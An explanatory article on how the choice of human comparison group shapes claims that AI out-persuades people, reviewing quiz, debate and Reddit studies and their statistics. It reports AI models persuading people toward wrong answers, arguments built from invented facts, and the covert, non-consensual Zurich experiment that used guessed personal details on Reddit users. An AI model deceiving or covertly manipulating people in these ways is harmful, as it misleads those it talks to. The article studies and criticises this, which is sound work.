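# Choosing the human comparison group when testing how persuasive AI is

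## What it means for an AI to beat humans at persuasion

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can change people's opinions or behaviour. Much of it also tests whether the model does this better than a person would. Researchers must then choose which people to compare the AI with, and that choice can determine the result. An AI whose measured effect stays the same may beat one group of people, tie with another and lose to a third. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. It found almost no average difference between AI and humans, but results varied widely between the studies, which had used quite different set-ups.

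In persuasion research, the people or human-made messages that a study compares an AI with are called its comparison group, or human baseline. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that no comparison is inherently more correct than another, because each suits a different goal. The paper gives an example from medicine, where the same drug can look useful against a placebo but useless against the treatment patients already get.

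### How a persuasion experiment works

The persuader, who may be a human or an AI, tries to change the mind of another person, the persuadee. In a typical study, the persuadees are members of the public who sign up online. Each one rates a policy statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns each persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control group in which nobody tries to persuade them on that issue. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

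Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference at the end comes from the persuaders or chance. Uneven dropout can spoil this. If bored people abandon the human conversations more often than the AI ones, the remaining persuadees in the two groups are no longer alike.

The control group is needed because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. People think harder the second time they see a question, or click a slightly different spot on the scale. Suppose all three groups start at an average of 50. The control group ends at 51, the people who talked to humans at 56, and the people who talked to the AI at 60. The persuasive effect is the difference from the control group, so the humans have an effect of 5 points and the AI 9.

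The AI's lead over the humans is 4 points with or without a control group, because subtracting the control group's 51 from both sides doesn't change the difference between them. Researchers need the control group to measure the size of each effect. Without it, they could not tell whether the losing side had persuaded anybody, or support a claim such as "nearly twice as persuasive". Some studies have the control group spend its time in much the same way as the other groups. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for example, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

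Many survey experiments ask people to rate their views only after the treatment. Researchers worried that asking beforehand would put people on alert, tempt them to repeat their first answer to stay consistent, or reveal the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared both designs in six studies and found similar effects, but far more precision when they asked twice. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports that to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a study needs about 1,000 people if they are asked only afterwards, and between 200 and 600 if they are also asked beforehand. That paper's larger test, with 13,163 American adults, found that asking first shrinks effects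 slightly, though too little to outweigh the gain in precision in most studies. The shrinkage should matter even less when comparing an AI with humans, because it applies to both.

The gap between two persuaders is usually smaller than the effect of either one, so measuring it precisely enough usually takes more people. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many.

Attitudes on a 0–100 scale are also only one measure of persuasion. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues gathered measured policy support, intentions, compliance and, in some cases, how effective the persuadees thought a message was, which may overstate how well it works. Some used five-point scales. Because the outcomes and scales differ, a one-point effect in one study may not be equivalent to a one-point effect in another.

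The format also matters. Everyone in a condition reads the same written message, while in a live conversation the persuader can answer each reply. Of the twelve comparisons in that meta-analysis, seven used single messages and five used conversations. A person may be good at one and poor at the other, and the two also differ in what a researcher can learn about an individual. A single message can go to thousands of readers, so its effect can be measured very precisely. Someone in a live chat talks to one person at a time and can hold only a limited number of conversations a day, so any one person's score stays rough. Typing speed also limits how much they can say, but it hardly matters to the writer of a message, who may have had a week and three drafts.

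### The average person, the 90th percentile and the best of a hundred

The humans' 5 points in the example above is an average, and individual persuaders will do better or worse. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the AI's effect remains 9 points and the human persuaders' true effects follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 5 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 2. About two-thirds of the humans would then be within one standard deviation of the average, between 3 and 7 points.

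The AI easily beats the average person, 9 points to 5. A tougher standard is the 90th percentile, the level at which a persuader outscores 90% of the group. That level is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, or 5 + 1.28 × 2 = 7.6 points. The AI beats this too, outscoring about 98% of the group.

The AI can beat 98% of people and still lose to the best of 100, because a group that size will usually include a couple of people from the other 2%. According to the table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 persuaders is expected to reach 5 + 2.5 × 2 = 10 points, which beats the AI's 9. With a pool of 27, the expected best is 9.0, a tie.

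The result changes again if the humans are more alike. Suppose the average is still 5 and the AI still scores 9, but the spread is only 0.7 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues estimated across their own human persuaders. The best of 100 then reaches only 5 + 2.5 × 0.7 ≈ 6.8 points.

| Human standard (invented numbers) | Spread of 2 points | AI at 9 points | Spread of 0.7 points | AI at 9 points |
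|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 5.0 | wins | 5.0 | wins |
| 90th percentile | 7.6 | wins | 5.9 | wins |
| Expected best of 10 | 8.1 | wins | 6.1 | wins |
| Expected best of 27 | 9.0 | ties | 6.4 | wins |
| Expected best of 100 | 10.0 | loses | 6.8 | wins |

So the spread matters as much as the average. A study that reports only how the average human did can't show whether the best humans would have beaten the AI, and searching more people makes up for a narrow spread only very slowly. Even with the wide spread of 2, doubling the pool from 100 people to 200 raises the expected best by only half a point. With the narrow spread, the bell curve implies that fewer than one person in a hundred million would match the AI, though a bell curve shouldn't be trusted that far from the average. A few people might be far more persuasive than the rest, and a study of a few dozen persuaders could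 easily miss them. The example also assumes that the researcher knows each person's true effect. Real scores are partly luck, so the top scorer is usually somewhat less persuasive than their score suggests.

Researchers in other parts of AI have had to choose between the same standards. In video games, they used to set 100% at the score of a near-beginner human and call programs that scored higher superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale. The median record was about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a game-playing program of the period.

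One set of human data can also give two very different baselines. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 1,729 people visual puzzles from a well-known test of AI reasoning. On the harder half of the puzzles, the average success rate was 64.2%, but at least one of the ten or so people who tried each puzzle solved it 98.8% of the time. A program that solved 80% would be above human level by the first figure and below it by the second. The second figure combines the successes of different people, so it doesn't describe any actual person. Similarly, if a persuasion study compares AI with the best human message on each issue, that baseline can be stronger than any single writer in the study.

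*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, distinguishes beating the median person from reaching the 99th percentile. It mentions the sample's top score as a stronger test, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to work out. That is a good practical reason to prefer a high percentile, since a maximum depends on who happened to be in the sample. A percentile still needs a stated comparison group. The framework's group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and the 99th percentile of that group might be an unremarkable score among professional campaigners.

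### What a researcher decides when choosing the humans

The human comparison group might be people who answer an advertisement on a survey platform, volunteers who argue for fun, or people who persuade for a living. Within any of these groups, the researcher can choose people at random, choose them for their credentials, or run an earlier test and keep those who did best. Credentials are easy to check, but someone who won a title in one kind of arguing may not be good at another. Testing people first measures the right skill but adds an experiment.

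The number of human persuaders matters as well as their skill. If a researcher hires five persuaders from the invented group with a spread of 2, their average will typically miss the group's true average by about 0.9 points, just by chance. Adding more persuadees will not reduce that error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, and warns that small samples make baselines noisy.

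Pay can affect how hard the human comparison group tries, which is easy to overlook. A flat fee rewards people for finishing, while a bonus for each mind changed rewards them for persuading, so there is no reason to expect the same effort under both. The puzzle-solvers in the study by LeGris and colleagues received $10, plus $1 if they solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. About a quarter of those on the harder set left before finishing, mostly without giving a reason. Measured human performance in such a study therefore depends partly on how much people will do for $10, and the average here ranges from 55.9% if all the skipped puzzles count as failures to 68.9% if they all count as successes.

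Preparation may matter more in persuasion than in puzzles. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of text about most political issues, so a person who first sees the topic when the chat opens starts with less knowledge, however persuasive they are. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at research, gave its experts more preparation. All 24 already had experience in the relevant field, and each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of further reading and a short written review before starting the task.

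Finally, researchers have to decide whether the contest uses written messages or live conversation, how long messages can be, how fast replies must come, and whether the AI works under the same limits. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same instructions, response format and tools. *TasteVal* gives humans and AI systems equal time, equal computing budgets and the same AI coding assistant, but bars the humans from using AI to design their experiments. Persuasion studies need a similar rule, because if a human persuader secretly pastes in a chatbot's answers, the study is comparing AI with AI.

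The same rule can affect an AI and a person differently. A ten-minute limit severely restricts a person typing but barely affects a chatbot that writes several paragraphs in a few seconds. A researcher might let each side work at its natural pace, because that is how the two would meet in practice, or slow the AI down to see whether it argues any better sentence for sentence. Both experiments are reasonable, and they can produce different winners.

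The AI is also selected. Someone chooses the model and writes its instructions, often after trying several versions. If a researcher picks the most persuasive of twenty sets of instructions and compares the AI with a random sample of human persuaders, some of the AI's lead may come from that choice.

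## Online crowdworkers, with and without pay for success

Crowdworkers, who do short tasks for a small fee on online platforms such as Prolific, are the easiest human persuaders to recruit. A researcher can hire hundreds of them quickly, usually from the same platform that supplies the persuadees. They are reasonable stand-ins for ordinary people but poor ones for professional persuaders, and someone paid a flat fee of three dollars may not try very hard. Several research teams have tried to motivate them by offering a bonus for success.

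### Lay writers against GPT-3 and Claude 3

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022, with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as the AI writers. Two of the experiments included human writers, one on a ban on smoking in public places and the other on a ban on assault weapons. For each ban, 50 people from Prolific wrote one message each and the AI wrote 50. The people and the AI got the same request, to try their best to write a persuasive message of about 200 words (250 for the weapons ban). The people also learned that a future participant would read their message, and that whoever wrote the most persuasive one would win $100. Only people who already supported the ban, at 60 or more out of 100, could write, so nobody had to argue against their own opinion.

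On the smoking ban, GPT-3's messages had a persuasive effect of 3.6 points and the human messages 3.4. On the weapons ban, GPT-3's messages had an effect of 1.8 points and the human messages 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the smoking experiment was too small to show that the two were about equally persuasive. Its 95% confidence interval for GPT-3's effect minus the human effect ran from −1.6 to +2.1 points, so GPT-3 could have been about half as persuasive as the human writers or more than one and a half times as persuasive.

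Bai and colleagues concluded that language models may have caught up with everyday people. They pointed out that their writers were laypeople, not political consultants or professional campaigners, and that experts might well write better messages. They also tested people as editors by having 300 participants for each ban read five AI messages and pick the one they thought most likely to persuade. The picked messages had effects of 5.0 and 2.4 points. Across both experiments, their effect was 0.9 points larger than that of unpicked AI messages, a difference just short of statistical significance.

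*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, made a similar comparison. It covered 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, with one claim on each side of every topic. For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. Three readers rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading each argument. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was not statistically significant.

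The AI's score in that study was an average over four sets of instructions. Anthropic told the model to make a compelling case in the first, to write like an expert persuader in the second, to use logical reasoning in the third, and that it could make up facts and sources in the fourth. Across the models, the fourth set produced the most persuasive arguments. If Anthropic had used only that set, Claude might have scored higher than the same human writers. The humans could write however they liked, but they were not given a matching instruction about making things up.

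Anthropic acknowledged that its writers, though perhaps good at writing, may have had no training in rhetoric or the psychology of influence, and that real experts might be more persuasive than both them and the AI. It added that this would not affect its other finding, that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. That is right, because any fixed group of writers can serve as a baseline for comparing models, though their skill matters once someone describes that baseline as "human level".

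### Live debates for a flat fee

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, moved from written messages to live conversation by having 900 American crowdworkers debate either GPT-4 or one another in writing for ten minutes. A computer picked the proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned each person a side. Each side had four minutes to make its case, three to answer the other side and three to conclude. The crowdworkers rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. They earned about $3.15 for a task that typically took 16 minutes, with no bonus for persuading their opponent.

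Half of the conditions gave the opponent six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The study's best-known figure is that GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This leaves out ties, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 won 64.4% of its debates. The figure comes from a statistical model in which the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal facts than against a human opponent without them, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

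For GPT-4 without the personal facts, the odds were only 21.9% higher, which the same formula converts to about 55%. The confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so this version of GPT-4 may have been no better than a crowdworker. Human opponents who received the personal facts did no better than those who didn't.

The experiment was too small to show that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, even though only the version with those facts clearly beat the humans. The original article reported a significant difference between the two versions, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

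Each human in these debates was both persuader and persuadee. They had a minute's notice of the topic and might not believe in the side they defended. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. The average human opponent therefore didn't persuade people at all, which makes it easy for an AI to do better. Disbelief in the assigned side probably wasn't the main reason the humans did worse. When Salvi and colleagues kept only opponents who already agreed with the side they argued, GPT-4 with personal facts still had a significant lead, though the estimate was very imprecise. GPT-4 also didn't win by writing more, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and the humans wrote longer texts. The researchers said the time limit may have handicapped the humans, and suggested competitive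 debaters and people from political campaigns for future comparisons.

### A quiz that paid persuaders for success

Human persuaders who are paid a flat fee may lose to an AI because they don't care whether they succeed. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies may have underestimated people by paying them little or nothing for success. The figures below come from their 2026 revision, which added a second experiment.

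The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and randomly assigned them to be quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one. One question, for example, was whether the Incan or the invented "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

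For every question, a computer randomly and privately assigned the persuader to push for the correct answer or the wrong one. Persuaders could see the correct answer to the factual questions and the recent trend for the forecasts. Each chat lasted two to three minutes, and both sides had to write at least two messages. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

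Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most successful of the 354 human persuaders received another £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate of the roughly 708 quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. Unlike attitude ratings, the quiz answers could earn money, so the quiz takers had a reason to think about the advice before following it.

The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer that the persuader was pushing.

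| Direction of persuasion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |
| Towards the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

These percentages understate the gap between Claude and the humans. Each question had two answers, and the computer chose at random which one the persuader argued for, so a quiz taker who ignored every message would still have complied half the time. Subtracting that 50% leaves about 17.5 points for Claude and 9.9 for the humans, which makes Claude nearly 1.8 times as persuasive. Claude also affected quiz accuracy more. People working alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 7.8 when they argued for the incorrect one, while Claude raised it by 12.2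 and lowered it by 15.1.

Claude's lead in truthful persuasion is weaker than its lead in deceptive persuasion. Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, since a truthful persuader could add little on those. The truthful lead fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the deceptive lead stayed at almost 10 points.

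Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on, so a study with one question per person would have found a considerably larger lead. Claude was about 13 points above the humans on the first question and lost roughly a point with each question after that, while the humans stayed level. The decline came mostly from attempts to mislead. After quiz takers had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Their compliance did not drop in this way after they caught a human.

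In the second experiment, 374 new quiz takers chatted with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. The researchers reused the human scores from the first experiment instead of hiring new human persuaders, and kept only the trivia and invented-answer questions that appeared in both quizzes. On those questions, compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with the humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepSeek was significantly better at deception (34.7% to 28.2%) but not at truthful persuasion.

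Claude scored 67.2% on the same questions, so the same set of paid humans clearly lost to one AI and roughly tied with the other. The DeepSeek comparison is less reliable because nobody randomly assigned quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human. The people who signed up for the second experiment may have been a little easier or harder to persuade than those in the first. The second experiment also reused the human scores from the first, so any luck in that sample of persuaders affects both comparisons.

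### What a bonus can and cannot change

People can be weak opponents for an AI because they lack effort or ability. A bonus for success mainly addresses effort, and how well it does so depends on its size and on who stands to get it. Humans who lose despite being offered a bonus may therefore still be weak opponents.

The bonus was also less new than the complaint about earlier studies implies. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the $100 prize for the best of 50 writers averaged $2 per writer. In the quiz, the 50 bonuses of £10 averaged £1.41, or about $1.80, for each of the 354 persuaders. The table adds another experiment that paid for each success, by Jared Moore and colleagues.

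| Experiment | What the humans did | Pay for success | Average bonus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Wrote one message | $100 for the best of 50 | $2 | No clear difference from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debated for ten minutes | None | None | No clear difference from GPT-4; lost to GPT-4 with personal facts |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Chatted about ten quiz questions | £10 each for the top 50 of 354 | £1.41 | Lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet; no clear overall difference from DeepSeek v3 |
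| Moore and colleagues | Played up to five persuasion games | $1 per success | $0.55 to $0.76 | Lost to o3 when it could see the other player's views; otherwise no clear difference |

The table shows no sign that people on a bonus do better against AI. The experiments also differ in their AI models, formats and topics, so this isn't evidence that bonuses are useless. Hölbling and colleagues tested model, conversation design and domain across a larger set of studies, but could not attribute the differences to any one of them. To isolate the effect of a bonus, an experiment would have to randomly assign persuaders to a flat fee or a large bonus for the same task. None of these teams did that, so their results can't show how much the bonuses helped.

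The rules of a bonus affect how strongly it motivates people. A prize for the top seventh gives little encouragement to someone who expects to finish in the middle. Luck also played a large part in the quiz, since each persuader worked with only one quiz taker. A bonus based on the number of successes partly rewards persuaders for being assigned more truthful questions. Humans succeeded in about 85% of truthful attempts and 35% of deceptive ones, so an average persuader could expect 7 successes with seven truthful questions out of ten, but only 5 with three.

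Hackenburg and colleagues later gave some of their human persuaders stronger incentives. For each conversation they paid £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so any improvement raised the persuader's pay, and they added prizes of up to £1,000 for the best four. The persuaders earned roughly £8 to £10 per conversation. But the researchers had chosen them for their results or debating records, so we can't tell how much the money alone affected their performance. The team paid random laypeople on terms close to the quiz's, with £12 an hour and £10 for the top tenth, and the AI beat them by 8.2 points.

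#### Effort

The quiz transcripts suggest that human persuaders did not put in much effort for £10. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70 despite instructions to be "very concise". Both sides sent a little over two messages per question, so a typical human message was about seven words long and a typical Claude message about 31. Almost anyone can type 14 words in less than a minute, and each chat lasted at least two minutes. Persuaders spent some of that time reading and waiting for replies, but many could probably have written more.

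In one chat, a quiz taker asked whether New Zealand lies southeast of Australia. The human persuader, who was supposed to argue for the correct answer, replied that New Zealand "sounds better" and, when asked how confident they were, said "very". Claude, discussing the same question with another quiz taker, mentioned the Tasman Sea and pointed out that the alternative, "New Tasmania", isn't a real place. The human persuader might have written more for a larger bonus.

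Reluctance to lie may also have held some people back, since the humans fell furthest short when pushing wrong answers. Claude was told that the exercise was a game its partner had consented to, and that lying was fine. More money might overcome a person's discomfort at misleading a stranger, though some people lied without extra pay. One told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

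#### Knowledge and typing speed

Paying persuaders for success does not give them more facts to use in a three-minute chat. The persuaders saw which answer was correct, but they had to supply the reasons themselves. One human correctly said that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, but when the quiz taker asked who had painted *The Ballet of the Swan*, the invented alternative, the persuader could only say that they didn't know that one. In its own chat, Claude described the face in *The Scream*, mentioned the painting's auction price and said that the other painting didn't exist. The rules banned web searches and AI tools, which closed off the main way a motivated person might have become better informed. The ban was still sensible, because a bonus also makes it more tempting to paste in a chatbot's answers. Salvi and colleagues had to throw out 20 debates for signs of AI use or plagiarism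 even though they paid no bonus.

Typing speed also limits how much people can write. Most persuaders could have written more than 14 words, but matching Claude's 70 while also reading and waiting for replies would have kept an ordinary typist busy for much of the chat. Testing whether length explains the AI's advantage would require experiments that control for it.

The experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reduced the knowledge gap by showing persuaders all the facts about three policy proposals. They had to get another player, who saw only some of those facts, to choose a particular proposal, and they did this by deciding which facts to reveal. Crowdworkers earned $15 an hour plus $1 for every success. The AI was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In some games the persuader could also see what the other player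 knew and valued, and in the rest they had to ask or guess.

When the other player was a person acting out assigned values, human persuaders succeeded in about 35% of games, whether or not they could see those values. The AI succeeded in 51% of games when it couldn't see the values and 66% when it could, but only the 66% was statistically significantly higher than the human rate. When the other players followed their own values, the AI again did significantly better than humans only when it could see those values. It then succeeded in 94% of games, compared with 54% for humans, but the 94% comes from just 18 games. Moore and colleagues discarded 55% of the games with assigned values and 65% of those where players followed their own, mostly because the other player's first choice didn't fit their values.

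In the role-play games, paid humans revealed about two facts per game, while o3 revealed about four. The humans had the facts in front of them, so lack of knowledge can't explain why they used so few. They may have been saving effort or misjudged what would work.

#### Skill

The same team found one task at which the humans were clearly better. They replaced the other player with a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only if the revealed facts justified it. Revealing everything would lead it to choose the wrong proposal. When persuaders could not see the program's values, humans succeeded in 29% of games and o3 in 6%. The humans asked more questions and then revealed fewer, better-chosen facts. People were easier to persuade than the program, and revealing many facts, as o3 did, worked well enough on them. The crowdworkers therefore had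 some persuasive skills that o3 lacked, but these gave them no advantage with human persuadees.

People also don't learn what works from being offered a bonus. In the quiz, Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and humans hedged about 40% more often than the AI models. An exploratory analysis by Schoenegger and colleagues linked the words of certainty to about 1.4 points of Claude's lead. If those words caused that part of the lead, humans who knew this could have narrowed the gap without spending more time or typing more. The explanation doesn't hold in every setting, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer such words than humans did and was still more persuasive. The human persuaders in the quiz also didn't improve with practice, as their compliance rate was no higher at the end of the ten questions than at the beginning.

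Outside the laboratory, commission may make salespeople work harder, but it also attracts people who expect to sell a lot and drives out those who don't. The quiz researchers ruled out this second effect by assigning the role of persuader at random after people had signed up, so the bonus could only motivate whoever got the role. This made the persuaders a fair sample of the people who had signed up, but it also meant that hardly any of them were there because they liked changing people's minds or had ever been good at it.

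## Reddit users who argue by choice

Unlike crowdworkers, who are paid to argue, people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, argue for free. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons for it, and others try to change their mind. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or modify the view, the poster awards it a "delta". Every reply made directly to the post has to challenge or question some part of the opinion, so researchers can treat each of these replies as an attempt at persuasion that either won a delta or didn't.

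The forum's users choose their own topics, so they often argue about things they already know or care about. They have no time limit and no assigned side. Their effort probably varies a lot, since one person may spend an hour on a reply and another may type a single line. They also have an easier audience than a professional campaigner, who has to persuade people who never asked for an argument.

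OpenAI and a team at the University of Zurich have both used the forum as a human baseline. OpenAI put its better models at roughly the 80th percentile of humans, while the Zurich team put its best AI at the 99th. These percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which AI was more persuasive.

### OpenAI's ratings of archived replies

OpenAI's test used old threads, and its models never posted on Reddit. The company collected posts from the forum, along with "existing persuasive human responses" to serve as the baseline, according to its *o1 system card* of September 2024. It then had its models reply to the posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, using written criteria. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings.

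The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed. They had not written the post and may never have held the opinion in it, so the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The human writers had been trying to convince one poster and did not know that a stranger would later score their reply against a list of criteria.

OpenAI did not explain how it chose the "persuasive" human replies. An 80th percentile score would be far more impressive against only replies that had won a delta, which are a small and successful minority, than against a much weaker baseline of ordinary replies.

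In that first set of results, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, o1-mini 69.5, GPT-4o 78.1 and o1-preview 81.8. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, put GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI's *deep research system card* gave the same range a few weeks later. OpenAI said it would count only performance above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. All these models are now well out of date.

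OpenAI soon dropped the Reddit test from its safety reporting. In the deep research card, it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence campaigns also depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure. The *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, left the test out and measured persuasion only with two games in which one AI tries to manipulate another. That April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, calls OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release over testing before it. OpenAI may still run the Reddit test privately, but it no longer has a formal role in release decisions.

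### The Zurich experiment on live threads

The Zurich team posted AI replies on the forum and counted deltas, so the person whose opinion was being challenged decided whether a reply had worked. The covert experiment drew widespread condemnation after its disclosure in April 2025, including over the lack of informed consent reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers dropped the study, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports, and never published it in a journal.

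The results come from an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while the experiment was still running. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts. A computer randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI:

- The generic version saw only the post.
- The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
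- The community-aligned version was a GPT-4o model with extra training on replies that had won deltas in the past.

The first two versions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For every post, the AI wrote 16 draft replies, and another AI picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content. The system then waited, usually for about 15 minutes, before posting it.

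| Replies | Share winning a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among active users | Percentile among "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% (13–25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% (12–23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% (5–14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human top-level replies | 2.7% (2–3%) | – | – |

The AI versions won deltas between 3.3 and 6.7 times as often as human replies. The personal details made no clear difference, since the generic version did almost as well without them. The community-aligned version, which was trained on winning human replies, won about half as many deltas as the other two, but it also used a different mix of models, so the training may not be the reason.

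These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team left out the 583 that later disappeared from the forum. Posters' decisions to delete may have been related to how the argument went, but this can't explain the AI's whole lead. The three rates imply roughly 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Even if the AI had won none on the missing posts, it would have won a delta on about 6.6% of all 1,061, still more than twice the human rate.

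The percentiles rank the AI against individual people. For the first column, the team took everyone who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment and calculated the share of each person's comments that had won a delta. The "experts" in the second column had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Both groups exclude people who comment only once or twice.

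### Ranking replies and ranking people

OpenAI defines its percentile unusually, as the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply is rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The Zurich percentile is the share of people whose success rate is lower than the AI's. The same AI can score very differently on the two measures because a mediocre arguer sometimes writes an excellent reply but rarely has an excellent average.

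An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose human replies have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some of that spread comes from differences in skill between writers, and the rest from variation among each writer's own replies. Suppose also that the writers' own averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the AI's replies average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.

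When we compare one AI reply with one human reply, the AI leads by 1.1 on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The AI reply therefore scores higher 78% of the time, which would put the AI at the 78th percentile on OpenAI's measure. To rank the AI against people, we instead compare its average score with each writer's average. The AI's average is 2.2 standard deviations above the average writer's (1.1 ÷ 0.5), which puts it above 98.6% of writers.

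These figures are close to the two that *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares: about the 78th percentile for GPT-4o in OpenAI's test and the 98th in the Zurich experiment. Linch took the gap of more than a standard deviation as evidence that typical experiments bring out less persuasive ability than the models have. The two percentiles are not evidence for this, because the example produces about the same gap with no change in the AI. The claim may still be true, especially as the Zurich team picked the best of 16 drafts.

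The definition also makes OpenAI's 95% threshold for superhuman performance much stricter than it sounds. In the example, an AI would have to average 2.33 to win 95% of its contests with random human replies. That is about 4.7 standard deviations above the average writer, and roughly one writer in 600,000 would reach it. OpenAI also concluded that its models did not outperform "top human writers", but its method can't establish that because OpenAI never scored individual writers.

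Ties add a smaller uncertainty, because OpenAI did not report how it counted them. Two replies rated from 1 to 5 will often get the same rating. If both sides' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a fifth of the pairs would tie. An AI as good as the humans would then score 40% if ties counted as losses, or 50% if they counted as half a win.

### How weak commenters raise the AI's percentile

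A percentile also depends on who else is in the group. If a forum has 20 regulars and 10 of them win deltas more often than the AI, the AI is at the 50th percentile. If researchers also count casual commenters, all of whom do worse than the AI, its percentile rises even though it is no more persuasive.

| People counted | Total | People who beat the AI | AI's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars only | 20 | 10 | 50th |
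| With 80 casual commenters | 100 | 10 | 90th |
| With 180 casual commenters | 200 | 10 | 95th |
| With 980 casual commenters | 1,000 | 10 | 99th |

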